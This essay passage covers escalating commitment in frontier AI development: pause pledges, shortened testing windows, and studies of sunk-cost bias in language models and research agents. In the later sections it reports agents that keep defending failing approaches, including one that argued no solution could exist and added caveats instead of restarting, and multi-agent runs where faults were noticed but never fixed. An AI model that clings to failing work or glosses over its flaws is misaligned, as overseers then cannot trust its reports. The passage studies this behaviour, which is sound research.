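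In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous abilities in its models. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will overtake it, and the world may be no safer.

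The publication Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. If leads last about seven weeks, a developer will seldom have a significant lead, so a pledge that depends on one will seldom apply. The new policy also makes a company's safety decisions depend on its competitors' progress, which doesn't show whether its own safeguards work.

Some companies still paused training voluntarily. OpenAI stopped some of its training in August and September 2026, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. OpenAI's two-week pause in August did not prevent it from launching GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. That pause was limited, and a longer one could have led to much larger losses. Still, a company that says it would lose too much by pausing should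 estimate how much.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match that commitment.

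Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

In the two-developer example, an agreement to pause is worth 6 to each side, but each could gain another 4 by secretly breaking it. Outside evaluators could make cheating harder to hide, so Amodei's first step would make the second more credible. The evaluators would need to see enough of a company's training to notice an undeclared run. An agreement also does little if a major developer stays out, since it can take business from the others.

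Competition makes developers more likely to continue with a known defect. It doesn't necessarily make them more likely to escalate, because continuing may be the better choice for a company whose competitors won't stop. If the companies had a working agreement to stop, one that still refused to repair its defect would need a different justification.

### Less time between warning and release

Testing a model takes time, and a company that expects to lose its lead in weeks will want to spend less of it. Suppose a fault appears at random, on average once in every 20 days of one tester's work. The chance of missing it is about 14% after 40 days of work (e⁻²), but 61% after 10 days (e⁻⁰·⁵). A company can make up for a short test by hiring more testers, since four people can do 40 days' work in 10 days. Extra testers don't help with a fault that takes months to develop, such as a user's growing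 dependence on a chatbot.

Managers also have less time to look into testers' doubts, like those about OpenAI's April 2025 update, or to investigate an incident before work resumes. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed work without properly investigating an incident.

Research by outsiders takes even longer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mainly tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Their 10 August version appeared after Anthropic had published its safety report on Opus 5. They plan to repeat the work with newer models, but those may also be out of date before the results appear. A developer can answer almost any published criticism by saying it concerns an old model, and sometimes this will be a good answer.

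Shorter intervals between releases probably cause more bad releases, but many of these won't count as escalation, because the decision-makers didn't yet know of the defect. Escalation becomes a risk afterwards, if a company keeps releasing models without checking whether an old warning still applies. Reusing tests partly solves this. A company that has built a test for sycophancy can run it on every later candidate without waiting for another complaint, though it will have to revise the test as models improve.

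When the field moves fast, people also learn of problems sooner. OpenAI began withdrawing the April 2025 update within three days of finishing its release, too soon for managers' careers to depend much on it. People on the public works and software projects in the older research often had years to become attached to them.

### When AI systems do the research

Developers increasingly delegate parts of their research to AI systems. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. An AI agent might be better than a person at abandoning a failing approach because it has no career to protect, but it learned from human writing and might have picked up people's habit of sticking with one.

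*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated Staw's investment experiment with o4-mini, an OpenAI model. In each of 2,000 trials, the model divided $20 million between two parts of a company, one of which had already received money. When that part had done badly, o4-mini gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model itself had made the first investment, and $5.18 million if somebody else had. Staw's students had done the opposite, giving more when the first investment had been their own.

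The model behaved differently when it conferred with another copy of itself. Barkett and colleagues had two copies exchange three rounds of messages after the first investment had failed. The pair escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy made the decision and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. This result needs checking before anyone relies on it, because the average allocations given for the two groups can't produce the overall average given for both. If it holds, it would be alarming for anyone who expects agents to correct each other.

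In the last experiment, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years. The executive was getting divorced, had a child's university fees to pay and held stock options tied to the division. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. The experiment had no comparison group without these pressures, and the stock options gave the character a selfish reason to support the division, so the result isn't clear evidence that past spending biased the model.

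Another problem is that models have read about the famous experiments. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B on several of these experiments. In one, the model had to compare the lengths of lines after several other participants all gave the same wrong answer. It never gave their answer when the task appeared routine, but it did so 83% of the time when the instructions named the experiment. A model may therefore be acting out what it knows a subject is supposed to do.

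Bose found no sunk cost effect in this model, whether the scenario was familiar or invented, and whether or not the instructions named the experiment. Older models also showed little escalation in a survey by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum, GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalating commitment, against 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports more variation among models. In a game that tests how long players stick with a goal after a better one appears, some models matched people's persistence much more closely than others.

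These were all short decisions about imaginary situations. An agent doing research works with a long record of its own earlier work, and this may matter more than any attitude to money. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave agents questions about invented people and events, and a small collection of documents to search. Some agents started with a record of ten searches that had followed a false trail. Others started with an equally long record of searches through irrelevant documents. Xiao and Yu then counted how many agents found the productive documents.

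The false trail made eight of the nine models tested less likely to change direction. For seven, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, changed direction in 87% of trials after the irrelevant searches but in only 23.5% after the false trail. The two records were about the same length, so length alone can't explain the difference. The agents were also instructed to continue from where they had left off, so some may simply have been following that instruction.

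Xiao and Yu found no detectable difference between agents told that the earlier work was their own and agents told that it was another assistant's. Self-justification therefore seems a poor explanation for what these agents did. The result also means that giving the decision to somebody new, which sometimes works for people, may fail if the new agent reads the old agent's notes. An agent that starts from the question alone would be a better check.

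Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on a task closer to real research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing for experiments to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the graders firmly rejected both papers.

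One question was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character since training. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests. It then argued that no such detector could exist and spent the rest of its time defending that claim. The separate AI reviewers it consulted pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human grader also found, and each of ten rounds of revision ended in a "weak reject". The agent responded by adding caveats, although it had more than half of its money left and could have started a fresh copy of itself that knew nothing about the failed attempts.

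The other agent also revised its paper repeatedly without abandoning its approach and starting again. Another run on the first question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, showed many of the same faults.

This resembles escalating commitment in that the agents received repeated bad news, continued anyway, and had time and money for an alternative. But they had to hand in a paper and couldn't report failure instead, which gave them a reason to finish something. They also dropped their most ambitious ideas too quickly, so their trouble was partly a lack of persistence. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work.

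Agents may also fail to act on available evidence that their work is going wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together. In most of them, the record already contained evidence that should have stopped the work, but no agent used it. Agents noticed a fault in about a third of the runs but never fixed it. The study covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes. Its researchers also used AI tools to classify the faults.

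This evidence suggests that AI systems are less prone than people to keep investing in a failing project when the decision is simple, at least when they decide alone. They seem more likely to get stuck in long projects, where earlier work shapes what they try next. Developers who delegate research to them could set a stopping rule before the work begins, let agents report failure without penalty, and have a new agent attempt the question without seeing the first one's notes. A second attempt costs more, but agents are cheap enough to restart that a laboratory can afford to do this more often than with a team of people.
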